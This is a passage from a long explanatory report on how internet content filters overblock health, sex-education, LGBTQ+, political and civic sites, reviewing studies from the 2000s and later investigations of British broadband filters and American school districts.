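| **Least restrictive** | Pornography | 1.4% | 0.5% | 87% |
| **Intermediate** | Also nudity, illegal drugs and weapons | 5% | 2.5% | 90% |
| **Most restrictive** | Every category a school or library might plausibly block | 24% | 23% | 91% |

The figures are averages across the six filters, and those for health are false-positive rates.

### What stricter settings bought

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest blocked about 4 percentage points more of the pornography and about 23 points more of the health information. The step from loosest to intermediate blocked 3.6 points more health information and 3 points more pornography, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. The step from intermediate to strictest blocked another 19 points of health information but only 1 more point of pornography. Because the published rates are rounded, that last gain could have been nearly 2 points,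 but the ratio would still have been at least 9 to 1.

The tradeoff was worse for people looking up health questions. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Comments on Mandatory Filtering and Blocking by ISPs* (2003), by a group campaigning against compulsory filters, quotes the foundation's summary as finding that only 1% of health search results were pornographic. That is about 32 pages. At the loosest setting, the filters caught an average of 62% of them, compared with 87% in deliberate searches for pornography, and missed about 12. Even if the strictest setting had caught all 12, it would have blocked about 550 more health sites than the loosest, or about 45 for each additional pornographic page caught.

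By the same figures, filters at the loosest setting blocked roughly 35 health sites (1.4% of 2,467) and 20 pornographic pages in health searches. If a teenager looking up a health topic met a block screen, the block was therefore probably a mistake, even though the filters let through nearly 99% of health sites.

The choice of product mattered much less than the choice of setting. At the loosest setting, the filters blocked 0.6% to 2.3% of health sites and 84% to 90% of pornography, so switching vendors could change a school's health blocking by less than two percentage points. Changing the settings could change it by more than twenty.

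At the loosest setting, filters blocked the recommended sites about a third as often as the sites from searches, probably because companies had checked well-known sites more carefully. At the strictest setting, the two rates were almost equal. This may be because careful checking corrects labeling mistakes but doesn't unblock a correctly labeled site in a category that the school has chosen to block.

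The 24% therefore includes deliberate blocks as well as errors. At the loosest setting, filters were set to block only pornography, so every blocked health site was an error. Some of the blocks at the strictest setting are hard to explain even as policy, including those on the Centers for Disease Control's diabetes pages and the site of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, a cancer doctors' association.

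### Safe sex, condoms and gay

The average of 1.4% combines topics that filters almost never blocked with a few that they blocked often. Filters blocked a much higher share of the results for three search terms than for the rest.

| Search term | Least restrictive | Intermediate | Most restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Condoms** | about 10% | 27% | 55% |
| **Safe sex** | about 10% | 20% | 50% |
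| **Gay** | about 10% | 24% | 60% |

The 10% is an average for the three terms. It is about seven times the rate for health sites in general, at a setting that was supposed to block only pornography. Sites blocked at that setting included a sex-education service run by Columbia University and a page on sexually transmitted diseases from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

At the strictest setting, filters blocked 6.9% of the sites on breast cancer, 23% on sexually transmitted diseases, 32% on pregnancy and 35% on birth control, according to CBS News' *Internet Filters Can Work*. A teenager who searched for "condoms" would have found more than half of the health sites blocked, a larger share than for "birth control", though someone typing either term may have wanted the same advice.

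The filters also blocked health information on subjects other than sex. At the intermediate setting, which added a category for illegal drugs, they blocked 25% of the health sites found by searching for "ecstasy". Victoria Rideout, a vice president of the foundation and a co-author of the study, said that attempts to block sites encouraging drug use could also block sites that help prevent it. The same setting blocked a directory of suicide hotlines and an information site about lung cancer.

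The researchers also reported the share of sites that at least one filter blocked, which was much higher. For health sites as a whole, it was 5% at the loosest setting and 63% at the strictest. For "safe sex", it was 33% and 91%. Heins and colleagues pointed out that a later article presented the 63% and 91% as if they were ordinary blocking rates. No student used six filters at once, so these figures are a poor measure of what any one reader lost. They are more relevant to a publisher trying to reach readers behind every filter.

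The six filters only partly agreed on which safe-sex sites to block. In total, 33% of the sites were blocked by at least one filter. That share would have been 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) if each filter had blocked a random 10% of the sites, and 10% if all six had blocked the same 10%. Some sites were therefore prone to blocking by several products, but many were blocked by just one.

### European sites in five languages

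The European Commission partly funded NetProtect, a project to build a pornography filter for parents and teachers that worked in English, French, German, Spanish and Greek. Before building it, Sylvie Brunessaux and colleagues tested ten existing filters, mostly home products. In October 2001 they published the results, which Heins and colleagues summarize. They tested the filters on 2,794 pornographic addresses and 1,655 harmless ones. Some of the harmless sites, such as news sites and web portals, were easy to classify, and the testers chose others because they expected them to confuse a filter.

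On average, the filters blocked 9% of the harmless sites. The rate was 13% for sites containing ambiguous words such as "kitty", 19% for sites about sex education and 22% for sites about gay and lesbian issues. The filters caught 52% of the pornography overall and 67% of it in English, so their average for the other four languages must have been below 52%. Heins and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of compiling lists of forbidden words in several languages. A parent in Athens probably got less protection from these filters than a parent in London. Researchers now also look for this kind of inequality between languages in the refusals of AI systems.

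The averages cover very different products. These were the three that caught the most pornography.

| Filter | Pornography blocked | Sex education blocked | Gay and lesbian issues blocked | Ambiguous words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Optenet** | 79% | 44% | 73% | 43% |
| **Cyber Snoop** | 65% | 59% | 55% | 29% |
| **SurfMonkey** | 65% | 22% | 13% | 20% |

Cyber Snoop and SurfMonkey blocked the same share of pornography, but Cyber Snoop blocked more than twice as much sex education and four times as many gay and lesbian sites. The choice of product evidently mattered a lot among these filters, unlike in the American test. Part of the difference may still come from settings, because the testers used each filter's "most secured profile", usually the one for the youngest children, and companies did not all define that profile the same way.

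Heins and colleagues object to testing the filters at their strictest setting. Many filters are supposed to block sex education and gay and lesbian sites at that setting, so a high blocking rate does not show that the software misread them. They argue that if the project wanted a filter that stopped pornography and let educational sites through, it should have tested each product on its pornography setting. The objection is fair with regard to accuracy, but the results still describe what a child would have lost if a parent had bought the software and chosen the strictest setting.

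The 9% is also low partly because of the easy sites. A companion report, *Report on Filtering Techniques and Approaches* (Rotta, 2001), shows how strong this effect can be. It gave results for a text classifier from Sail Labs, a German company in the NetProtect consortium. The harmless part of the test corpus consisted of about 5,000 Reuters news articles and 110 specially collected web pages. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.3% of the harmless material overall, but 13% of the web pages. Thirteen percent of 110 is about 14 pages, or 0.3% of the roughly 5,110 items, so practically all the errors must have been among the web pages, and the news articles lowered the overall rate by adding harmless items that the classifier almost never blocked.

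NetProtect later built its prototype with Optenet, the filter that had caught the most pornography and also blocked 73% of the gay and lesbian sites.

### Australian results by category

Australian rules required most internet providers to offer customers an optional filter from an approved list. The broadcasting regulator and the nonprofit NetAlert asked CSIRO, the national science agency, to test some of these filters. Greenfield, Rickwood and Tran ran 14 of the 24 listed products against 895 sites in 28 categories, and the regulator released their report in March 2002. They gave results as rough percentages, shown below for three of the products.

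| Category | N2H2, maximum filtering | AOL, Mature Teen | Internet Sheriff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pornography and erotica** | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| **Sex education** | 40% | 15% | 25% |
| **Gay rights and politics** | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| **Drug education** | 15% | 5% | 18% |

The first two columns come from Heins and colleagues. Electronic Frontiers Australia read the third column from the report's bar charts, to within a point or two. AOL's Mature Teen setting blocked 5 percentage points less pornography than N2H2 and less than half as much sex education. AOL's stricter Young Teen setting performed much like N2H2, so much of the difference between Mature Teen and N2H2 comes from how strict the settings are, as in the American study.

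Internet Sheriff's results are the most relevant to civic information. It blocked about 2% of the sites in the general politics category but about half of those on gay rights and politics, so the first figure alone understates how much political material it blocked. The categories were small, some with as few as 20 sites. In a category of that size, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%, but even 27% is far above 2%.

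Electronic Frontiers Australia argued that Internet Sheriff should not have blocked any of this at the settings in use. That claim goes too far for sex education, because the vendor had switched on a category for non-explicit sexual material. It is more convincing for gay rights, because none of the blocked categories obviously covers politics.

Heins and colleagues criticize the CSIRO report for not listing the sites, not explaining how the researchers found them, and giving inconsistent numbers of categories. They also say it did not make clear whether a filter should block sites under headings such as "nudism" or "atheism/anti-church". Since the researchers generally used maximum settings, readers could disagree about whether a high figure in those categories showed a fault or correct operation. The figures are best used to compare categories within one product.

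In passages that the journalist McCullagh sent to his mailing list (*Australian government publishes censorware effectiveness report*, 2002), the Australian researchers observed that block lists reflect the values of their compilers, which might not be Australian values. They also wrote that the more effective filters are, "the more they risk intruding on general Internet usage." White lists, which block everything except approved sites, were the extreme case, and two such products blocked almost every site in every category. The regulator nevertheless thought white lists suitable for primary school children because young children have less need of the wider internet, according to NetFamilyNews' *Australian study on 14 filters' effectiveness* (2002).

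### The settings schools actually used

News organizations drew opposite lessons from the JAMA study, and its numbers support both. CBS News headlined its account "Internet Filters Can Work", while Kaiser Health News used "Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says".

KFF concluded in *See No Evil* (2002) that the usual school and library filters could block pornography without much harm to health research, "but only if they aren't set at their most restrictive levels." Rideout told the Associated Press that "a little filtering is probably OK". The researchers thought that at the loosest setting, spelling errors, poor search skills and uneven search engines were bigger obstacles for teenagers than the filter. N2H2 called the study a major victory for filtering.

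The Australia Institute, a think tank, cited the 1.4% average in a proposal to make every Australian internet provider filter pornography. Electronic Frontiers Australia replied that the average included subjects such as diabetes, which filters seldom blocked, and obscured the 10% blocking rate for condoms, safe sex and gay health. This objection is sound and applies to anyone who quotes the average without the rates for individual topics.

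The second reading depends on which settings schools and libraries used. The study included a survey of 20 school districts and library systems, and only one of them used the least restrictive setting, according to InternetNews' *Study*. The sample is small, but if it was random, it is unlikely that more than about a quarter of all such systems used that setting, on which the favorable reading depends. InternetNews wrote that many institutions chose the strictest level, while the Associated Press described the intermediate level as the common one, but neither gave a count.

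At the intermediate level, students would have lost access to 5% of health sites overall and 20% to 27% of those on condoms, safe sex and gay health. If half the institutions used the intermediate level and half the strictest, the overall loss would have been about 14%, ten times the 1.4% that supporters of filtering quoted. These higher figures are the relevant ones for estimating the harm filters did at the time. The 1.4% is better evidence of how much health information filters had to block, since a school could have reduced its loss to that level by changing its settings.

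The study did not track whether people found the blocked information elsewhere. Caroline Richardson, a family doctor and its lead author, doubted that everyone would. She pointed out that people without internet access at home were also at higher risk for some of the medical problems they might want to read about, and that many teenagers avoid asking doctors about sex because they are embarrassed or worried about confidentiality. Such teenagers seem unlikely to ask a librarian to unblock a page about condoms. Under the E-rate program, the clause allowing filters to be disabled, which had reassured the Supreme Court, covered only adults.

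CIPA let each school or library decide how strict its filter should be. Richardson and her coauthors argued that this choice mattered at least as much as whether to install a filter, and that institutions should treat it as policy instead of leaving it to network administrators. Larry Magid, who wrote the CBS article, recommended blocking only pornography, which he thought would satisfy the law, and teaching students to deal with hate sites and drug promotion. Many schools block more than that. The Markup's *Online censorship in schools is more pervasive than expected, new data shows* (2025) describes a 2024 investigation in which its reporters found school districts blocking far more than federal law requires, including sex education and LGBTQ+ resources on suicide prevention.

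## A random sample of the web, 2005 to 2006

The tests of 2001 and 2002 compared products, settings and topics, but none could estimate how much of the whole web a filter would block by mistake. Edelman took his addresses from Yahoo's directory, Richardson's team used 30 search terms, and Finnell used three libraries' logs. An estimate for the whole web needs a sample in which every page has a known chance of selection, and the search companies had the best lists for drawing one. In 2005 the US Justice Department set out to get those lists by subpoena.

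The department was defending the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), a 1998 law separate from the library statute. Under COPA, commercial web publishers could face six months in prison and a $50,000 fine for making material "harmful to minors" available to anyone under 17, unless they checked visitors' ages, for instance by asking for a credit card. The ACLU sued with a group of publishers that included Salon and the sex-education site Scarleteen, and the courts kept the law from taking effect. In 2004 the Supreme Court left it blocked and sent the case back for trial, where the government would have to prove that COPA would protect children better than filters, which restrict speech only at the receiving end.

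The government had defended filters against the ACLU in the library case, but now it had a reason to show that they failed, and the ACLU had a reason to show that they worked. The ACLU's two positions are compatible because a parent who installs a filter at home does not restrict what other adults can read.

### Three ways to draw pages

The department hired Philip Stark, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He designed the study and drew the samples, and a team led by Paul Mewett at CRA International opened the pages, sorted them and ran the filters. Stark describes three sources of pages in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*.

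- **Search indexes.** An index is the list of pages that a search engine can return. Stark had a random million pages from MSN's index and 50,000 from Google's, and the team tried to open about 40,000 of the first set and 11,000 of the second.
- **Ordinary searches.** AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo handed over a week of queries, about 1.3 billion in all. Stark sampled these at random, weighting them by how often people made each search, and the team looked at the first ten results.
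- **Popular searches.** The team also looked at the first ten results for the 685 most popular queries of the winter of 2005 to 2006, as listed by Wordtracker, a company that sells such rankings.

The government's lawyers wanted both a sample of addresses, to describe what search engines had indexed, and a sample of queries, to describe what the engines returned to users (Keisler, Hirt and McElvain, 2006, *Reply Memorandum in Support of the Motion to Compel Compliance*).

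The department first demanded every address in Google's index and two months of queries, but Google resisted, and the department eventually reduced its demand to 50,000 addresses and 5,000 queries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Compel Compliance* (2006) gave the government the addresses but not the queries, because the court thought the queries would add little and disclosing them might reduce users' trust in Google. The sample of ordinary searches therefore leaves out Google, the market leader, which had about 45% of the search business.

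Even so, this design was much better than the earlier ones. Stark could not identify a random sample in any of the six filter tests that the ACLU's expert cited. In one, eTesting Laboratories searched for pornography by typing "free adult sex" into Google. Filter companies could easily run the same search, so a test based on its results probably overstates how well their products work.

### What the filters caught and missed

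Stark reported results for 15 combinations of product and setting, four of which are in the table. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Google's index and the second is for MSN's.

| Filter and setting | Adult pages missed, indexes | Clean pages blocked, indexes | Adult pages missed, popular searches | Clean pages blocked, popular searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AOL Mature Teen** | 8.9%, 8.6% | 22.6%, 23.6% | 1.3% | 19.6% |
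| **MSN Pornography** | 16.8%, 18.7% | 19.6%, 10.3% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| **SafeEyes** | 16.2%, 15.2% | 3.3%, 3.2% | 2.0% | 16.5% |
| **Norton default** | 60.2%, 54.9% | 1.4%, 0.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% |

AOL's Mature Teen setting, which Stark called the most restrictive, caught the most pornography in the indexes. Compared with SafeEyes, it caught about 7 more of every 100 adult pages but also blocked about 20 more of every 100 clean ones. Norton blocked very few clean pages but missed more than half of the adult ones.

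The miss rates in the table are less certain than the overblocking rates. Only about 110 of the pages that opened from Google's index were pornographic, so AOL's 8.9% miss rate represents about ten pages. Stark's 95% lower confidence limit for that rate was 5.6%. His lower limit for the share of clean pages that AOL blocked was 18.4%, so chance cannot explain the overblocking.

All four filters missed much less of the pornography in popular results, probably because filter companies check popular sites first. But SafeEyes blocked 16.5% of the clean pages in popular results, more than five times the 3% it had blocked in the indexes.

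Random sampling also makes it possible to estimate totals for the whole web, which the court in the library case could not do. Mewett estimated that search engines could index 25 to 64 billion pages. If the two sampled indexes were typical of those pages, Norton's default setting would have wrongly blocked at least 170 million of them, and AOL's Mature Teen setting more than 5 billion.

### Twenty-two clean pages for each adult page

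About 1.1% of the pages in each index were pornographic. Out of 10,000 pages in Google's index, about 110 were pornographic and 9,890 were not. AOL's filter blocked 91.1% of the pornographic pages, or about 100, and 22.6% of the others, or about 2,235. It therefore blocked about 22 clean pages for every pornographic page it blocked, and 2,235 of its 2,335 blocks, or 96%, were wrong. The same calculation for MSN's index gives a ratio of about 23 to one.

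The number of wrong blocks for each right one is

(*p* / *d*) × (*a* / *f*),

where, as before, *p* and *d* are the fractions of acceptable and forbidden pages that the filter blocks, and *a* and *f* are the numbers of each. The first factor depends on how well the filter tells the two apart. The second depends only on how rare the forbidden pages are, and in the indexes it is about 90. Even a filter that caught every adult page could block no more than about 1.1% of the clean ones if half its blocks were to be right. Norton's default setting came close to 1.1%, but because it also missed so much pornography, 58% to 76% of its blocks in the indexes were still wrong.

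The ratio for AOL's filter was much lower in the other two samples.

| Pages sampled | Share that were adult | Clean pages blocked | Adult pages blocked | Clean pages blocked per adult page blocked | False-block share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indexes** | 1.1% | 23% to 24% | 91% | 22 to 23 | 96% |
| **Ordinary searches** | 1.7% | 12.5% | 94% | 7.6 | 88% |
| **Popular searches** | 14.1% | 19.6% | 99% | 1.1 | 52% |

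The ratios are Stark's, and the false-block shares are calculated from them. The rounded rates for popular searches give a ratio of 1.2 rather than 1.1, perhaps because some of those results were neither clean nor adult and the simple calculation counts them as clean.

The two drops in the ratio have different causes. From the indexes to ordinary searches, the ratio fell because adult pages became somewhat more common and AOL's filter blocked a much smaller share of clean pages. From ordinary to popular searches, the share of clean pages blocked rose from 12.5% to 19.6%. The ratio still fell because so many popular searches were for pornography that the filter had far more adult pages to catch. Anyone comparing only the ratios would think that the filter did the least damage on popular searches, although it was more likely to block a given clean page there than in ordinary searches.

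The choice of sample depends on whether the loss being measured is to publishers or to readers. The index sample counts every page equally, however few people visit it, so it suits estimating the chance that the filter makes a publisher's page unreachable. The sample of ordinary searches is the best of the three for measuring the loss to readers, because it weights pages by how often they appear in search results. The sample of popular searches covers what large numbers of people look for, but it excludes nearly all rare queries, such as a search for a candidate for county office.

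None of the samples isolates children. The queries came with no information about who typed them, and Google objected that they mixed adults, minors and automated programs. Keisler and colleagues replied that the study needed only aggregate figures. That answer is fair for testing software in general, but less so for predicting how a filter would affect a 14-year-old's homework.

Finnell's false-block shares of 5% to 15% were far below the 96% here, probably mainly because library patrons who ran into a filter were often looking for pornography, which is rare in a random sample from an index.

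### Clean pages with no mention of sex

For anyone interested in health information, the study's main weakness is how the team sorted the pages. Of the 63,105 pages that opened, the team placed 60,833 in a category for pages with no nudity and no reference to sex, and 1,382 under adult entertainment. The remaining 890 were in between and included pages that showed genitals in an artistic or educational context. Stark drew the clean pages for his filter tests only from the 60,833.

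A page about condoms refers to sex, so it could not be in the clean group. Such pages were among the hardest for filters in Richardson's study. Stark's false-positive rates therefore describe pages that should have been easy to classify, which makes AOL's 23% more striking.

Leaving out the 890 pages makes little difference to the averages for strict filters. Those pages were 1.4% of the pages that opened, so even if all of them were acceptable and a filter blocked every one, its false-positive rate would have risen by less than 1.5 percentage points. For Norton, that increase could have more than doubled the rate. A filter could also have blocked every sexual-health page in the sample without changing the figures Stark reported.

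Most civic pages contain no reference to sex, so they belonged in the clean group, but Stark did not break that group down by subject. A random sample of the web would also need to be very large to measure how often filters block civic pages. If one page in a thousand concerned local elections, a test on 1,000 clean pages would include about one. To estimate the blocking rate for a rare subject, a researcher has to sample that subject separately, as Richardson's team did for health.

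### What each side made of it

At the trial in the fall of 2006, the ACLU used the government's own study against it. "Filters are more than 90 percent effective, according to Stark," its lawyer Chris Hansen told the Associated Press. In the index samples, only AOL's filter was that effective, and it also blocked nearly a quarter of clean pages. Other filters caught as little as 40% of the pornography. For popular searches, almost all the filters were more than 90% effective. Hansen also cited Stark's finding that about half of the pornographic pages in the indexes were foreign and so beyond COPA's reach.

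The government stressed overblocking, and Mewett testified that AOL's filter had blocked 19.6% of the clean pages in popular results. The government could also argue that the pornography people actually came across was mostly American, since about 88% of the adult pages in each search sample were domestic.

Judge Lowell Reed ruled for the ACLU in March 2007 and permanently barred the government from enforcing COPA. In *Final Adjudication*, Reed (2007) wrote that even the government's own study showed "all but the worst performing filters are far more effective than COPA". He also found the law too broad and too vague. He relied on the index samples for the foreign share and dismissed the search results as irrelevant, but his summary of how well filters worked cited a success rate of nearly 99%, which comes from popular searches. Both choices of data favored the ACLU, but they probably did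 not change the outcome, because filters could block foreign sites and COPA could not reach them at all.

Reed did not accept the study's overblocking rates because Mewett could not always limit a filter to sexual material. AOL's Mature Teen setting was also meant to block violence, so some of the blocks he counted as mistakes were intended. This is a good reason not to call all of AOL's 23% error, but violent pages probably don't account for most of it, since they would have to make up a large part of the web. The objection also does not obviously apply to MSN's filter, which blocked 10% to 20% of clean pages in the indexes on a setting named "Pornography".

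He also called both kinds of rate "overblocking", listing Finnell's false-block shares a few paragraphs before Mewett's false-positive rates. On Finnell's measure, AOL's filter would have scored 96% in the indexes.

Overblocking mattered little to the decision. Reed considered underblocking the more important error because the case was about keeping pornography from children, and he noted that parents could add a wrongly blocked page to the filter's list of approved sites. This would have been a lot of work with AOL's filter, which blocked one in eight clean pages in ordinary search results. On average, a child would have lost at least one harmless result from every ten. Reed also quoted a National Research Council report which found that filters could be highly effective "if the inability to access large amounts of appropriate material is acceptable."

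## Filters in search engines, home broadband and schools

The remedy Judge Reed relied on, a parent's own list of approved sites, works for software on a family's computer. Search engines, internet providers and school districts filter for thousands or millions of people, most of whom cannot edit the list and some of whom cannot tell that a filter has removed anything.

### Pages missing from Google SafeSearch

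In 2000 Google introduced SafeSearch, an optional setting meant to remove pornography and explicit sexual content from search results. Edelman tested it in the spring of 2003 for *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch*. He ran about 2,500 searches with the setting off and again with it on, and found 15,796 addresses that appeared only in the unfiltered results. A SafeSearch user would not have noticed they were missing, because Google showed no notice and moved the next result up.

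The missing pages included Thomas, the Library of Congress's index of federal legislation, along with the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, the Vermont Republican Party and the White House drug-policy office. *Sites Omitted from Google SafeSearch*, Edelman's list of highlights, also lists the Wisconsin legislature, the Michigan Department of State and Pat Buchanan's archived 2000 presidential campaign site. Buchanan's site was the top ordinary result for "buchanan". SafeSearch also dropped a federal health agency, a University of Iowa handbook for family doctors, and news articles from the BBC and the New York Times.

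Edelman grouped some of his searches by subject and reported how many had lost at least one result.

| Searches for | Lost at least one of the top 10 results | Lost at least one of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **National newspapers** | 54% | 100% |
| **Countries** | 26% | 99% |
| **American presidents** | 23% | 98% |
| **States and state capitals** | 16% | 98% |
| **House and Senate committees** | 8% | 98% |

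These figures are shares of searches that lost at least one result, so they are higher than the share of results removed. If each result has the same independent chance *r* of being dropped, the share of searches that lose at least one of *n* results is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For states and capitals, the top-10 figure implies an *r* of about 1.7% and the top-100 figure about 3.8%. SafeSearch therefore probably removed a few percent of the results on these subjects, and a smaller share of the top-ranked ones. The true rate would be higher if the omissions were concentrated in certain searches. Some omissions were correct, although Edelman judged that the overwhelming majority of the pages omitted for states and capitals were not sexually explicit.

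Google admitted that the filter was imperfect but said the test was too, according to Search Engine Watch's *Harvard Criticizes Google’s Adult Content Filter*. SafeSearch automatically left out any page that Google knew only through links from other sites and had not read itself, for instance because the owner had told search engines not to read it. Edelman checked this explanation and found that Google had no stored copy of 26.7% of the missing pages. The rule does not explain the other missing pages, about 11,600 in all. It may explain why several civic pages were missing, including those of the Wisconsin legislature and the Michigan Department of State, but people searching with SafeSearch still did not see them. Google had not documented the rule, so the owners of those sites had no reason to suspect a problem.

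Google's help pages originally told users how to report an explicit site SafeSearch had missed, but not how to report a harmless one it had removed. Google had added the second procedure by April 10, 2003, but it could not have helped many readers, since people can't report a page they don't know is missing. Justice Stevens made the same point about library filters, though library patrons at least saw a denial screen. Edelman suggested that Google tell users how many results it had excluded and offer a link to the full list.

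### Testing addresses on British networks

In 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron announced that Britain's four largest broadband providers, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, had agreed to offer filters covering every device in a home, though no law required them to. Mobile networks already had filters, which several switched on by default, and customers generally had to prove they were over 18 to remove them.

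The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, launched a testing tool called Blocked in July 2014. The group's 2019 report, *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*, explains how the tool works. A visitor enters a web address, and the system sends it to probes, which are test connections on the main broadband and mobile networks. Each probe requests the page and reports what it receives. The project keeps one filtered and one unfiltered line for each provider. It records a block if the filtered line returns the provider's standard block page. The unfiltered line helps to rule out sites that are offline.

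In the first large test, about 10% of the 100,000 most popular websites were blocked by at least one provider's default filter, and 20% with strict settings. TalkTalk blocked the political blog Guido Fawkes, whose editor, Paul Staines, said, "The only people who block us are them and the Chinese government," according to ITPro's *UK ISPs block 1/5 websites on child protection grounds*. As with the American health study, counting every site that at least one filter blocks overstates what any one household loses. The count also includes pornography that the filters were right to block.

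By 2019 the project had tested more than 35 million domains and found over 760,000 that at least one network blocked. Each of the four big broadband providers blocked between 0.9% and 1.4% of the domains tested on its network. The providers told Open Rights Group that they misclassified only 0.01% of sites. Even at that rate, each provider would have misclassified about 2,300 of the domains tested on its network. If every mistake was an overblock, that would be roughly 1% of its blocks.

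The real number of mistakes was probably higher than the providers' figure, which implies about 9,200 across the four broadband networks on all subjects. A keyword search of the project's database for wedding businesses alone found 1,718 sites still blocked, with 3,739 separate blocks across broadband and mobile networks. Open Rights Group had checked this list only lightly, but few wedding photographers and caterers publish anything that a family filter should block.

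All four mobile networks had agreed to follow one written standard, set by the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), so comparing them gave the project another check on accuracy. About 174,000 of the domains tested on all four were blocked by at least one network, but only 42% of these were blocked by all four. For each of the other 58%, at least one network must have blocked a site the standard allowed or allowed a site it did not, but the comparison does not show which network was wrong.

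### Charities and advice sites

Blocked also lets visitors ask a provider to lift a block. Between July 2017 and early 2019, visitors sent requests about 857 domains, which Open Rights Group sorted by subject.

| Type of site | Domains reported | Unblocked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Counselling, support and mental health** | 122 | 98 |
| **Charities and nonprofits** | 68 | 55 |
| **Advice on drugs, alcohol and abuse** | 52 | 44 |
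| **LGBTQ+** | 40 | 27 |
| **Religious** | 21 | 19 |
| **Political** | 17 | 6 |

The sites included Beam, which raises money to train homeless people for work, and CARIS Islington, a London charity that runs a bereavement service and a winter night shelter. The providers unblocked most of the reported support sites, which suggests that the blocks were errors by the providers' own standards. They unblocked only about a third of the political sites, but the number of sites is so small that this is weak evidence that the providers treated the two groups differently.

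These numbers are not enough to calculate a false-positive rate. In the notation used earlier, a filter that checks *a* acceptable sites and blocks a fraction *p* of them makes *pa* wrongful blocks. If *c* is the chance that somebody notices and reports a given block, the project receives about *pac* reports. The number of reports can therefore be large because the filter is bad, the type of site is common or the owners are unusually alert.

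The value of *c* can change greatly while the filter stays the same. In 2015 a working group of the government's child-safety council noted that no site owner had reported overblocking through Internet Matters, the providers' official channel. Between 2017 and early 2019, blocked users sent 1,881 reports to the same industry. Open Rights Group argues that most owners never suspect a block, especially on a network they do not use, and that many found out by accident. The group's own tool also affected the mix of reports, because it encouraged volunteers to check charities, advice lines and counselling sites.

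Nearly 70% of the requests from site owners concerned businesses. Open Rights Group attributes this to business owners hearing from customers on many networks and having money at stake, whereas a personal site may stay blocked because nobody tells its owner.

Keyword searches of the database don't rely on reports, but they cover only blocked sites, so they can't show what share of sites is blocked. The best evidence of that share comes from a smaller test that started from a list of about 9,000 Scottish charity websites rather than from complaints. One or more providers blocked around 50 of them, or 0.6%. That rate is low, but the blocked sites included a Dundee project for people under 25 with questions about their sexuality and a Glasgow service for young women who had survived rape or abuse.

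The harm also depends on how many people use the filter. Open Rights Group roughly estimated that 3.7 million homes used the four broadband filters, and more than half of them were Sky customers. A wrongful block by Sky therefore probably kept a site from far more homes than the same mistake by BT, where only about 6% of customers used the filter.

### Waiting for a correction

Providers took an average of eight days to answer unblocking requests in 2018. EE, a mobile network, averaged 3 days and Vodafone 21. At the eight-day average, a candidate who requested unblocking a week before polling day could expect an answer the day after the vote.

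The average leaves out requests that nobody answered. The project logged replies to only 139 of the 1,072 reports sent in 2018. It began collecting replies that August, TalkTalk and Plusnet sent it none, and O2 wrote directly to the people who had complained. Providers often lifted blocks without saying so, and by March 2019 the blocks in 732 of the reports were gone. Another 294 reports remained unresolved, and Open Rights Group judged that 153 of these involved blocks that broke the provider's own rules.

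Someone who disagreed with a mobile network's decision could appeal to the BBFC, which aimed to rule within five working days. Few site owners appealed, perhaps because the networks seldom explained how. The rulings had little effect on other sites. The BBFC repeatedly told networks to unblock commercial VPNs, which encrypt a user's traffic, but the networks unblocked only the sites named in each appeal.

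The broadband providers passed complaints to the companies that supplied their filters and offered no appeal against the answer. BT said in its automated reply that neither it nor its supplier would correspond about an investigation. One supplier agreed to unblock the Suicide Project, a site where people share experiences of suicidal feelings, by moving it to the category "Leisure & Recreation".

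Encryption has since made broadband blocks harder to notice. When a website uses a secure connection, the provider cannot replace the page with a block notice, so the page fails to load and the visitor may blame the site. Blocked probably undercounts blocks as a result, since it recognizes them only by their notices. The provider also cannot see which page someone has requested, so it must block the whole domain or none of it, which tends to spare very large sites and hurt small ones.

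### School districts' blocking records

CIPA requires American schools, like libraries, to use filters if they take federal internet discounts. In 2024 The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, asked 26 school districts in 14 states for records of the websites they had blocked over about a month. Sixteen districts in 11 states supplied some records, and nine of the other ten said that releasing them would endanger their cybersecurity. Eight of the 16 provided web addresses, and the rest gave only categories.

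According to The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024), its reporters began with the 15 districts that had banned the most library books, then added others, mostly ones that used a filter called iboss. The sample therefore does not represent American schools as a whole, and the records are better evidence of what filters can block than of how often an average school blocks it.

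The 16 districts together logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. That total includes advertisements and images that failed to load on pages that otherwise opened, so it is far larger than the number of times a student saw a denial screen. Games, social media, advertising and entertainment were the most-blocked categories. Pornography and nudity did not reach the top ten in any of the 13 districts that shared category data, and they reached the top 20 in only two. Students may seldom look for pornography on a school network, but most of the blocking evidently had little to do with the law that requires the filters.

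The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) reports that Rockwood School District in Missouri blocked a "human sexuality" category supplied by the company behind its ContentKeeper filter. The category included almost 50 LGBTQ+ sites that appeared in the district's records, and The Markup found no pornographic images on any of them. The district had unblocked the Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention service, for high schoolers but not for younger students. The filter also blocked the LGBTQ+ Victory Fund, which supports candidates for public office, while allowing sites opposed to LGBTQ+ rights. A federal court had ruled against another Missouri district over a similar imbalance more than a decade earlier. Bob Deneau, Rockwood's chief information officer, said his department asked whether a category had an educational purpose before unblocking it.

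Eight of the 13 districts blocked sites labeled "sex education" or "abortion", and nine blocked a general health category. In two days, Fort Worth's filter blocked news websites 648 times and education websites about 3,800 times. In Manatee County, Florida, the records include blocks on Fox News, a Tampa Bay television station, Google Scholar and several dictionaries.

Manatee's chief technology officer, Scott Hansen, replied that many of those sites were open to the district's own students and staff, and that the filter blocked them only for guests, such as visiting sports teams. Rockwood gave a similar explanation for blocking sites such as the Centers for Disease Control's. The data is weaker because the records do not show what type of user made each request. The Markup checked its highlighted examples with districts and students, but its totals include guests. Manatee's own students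 still could not open the local public library's catalog.

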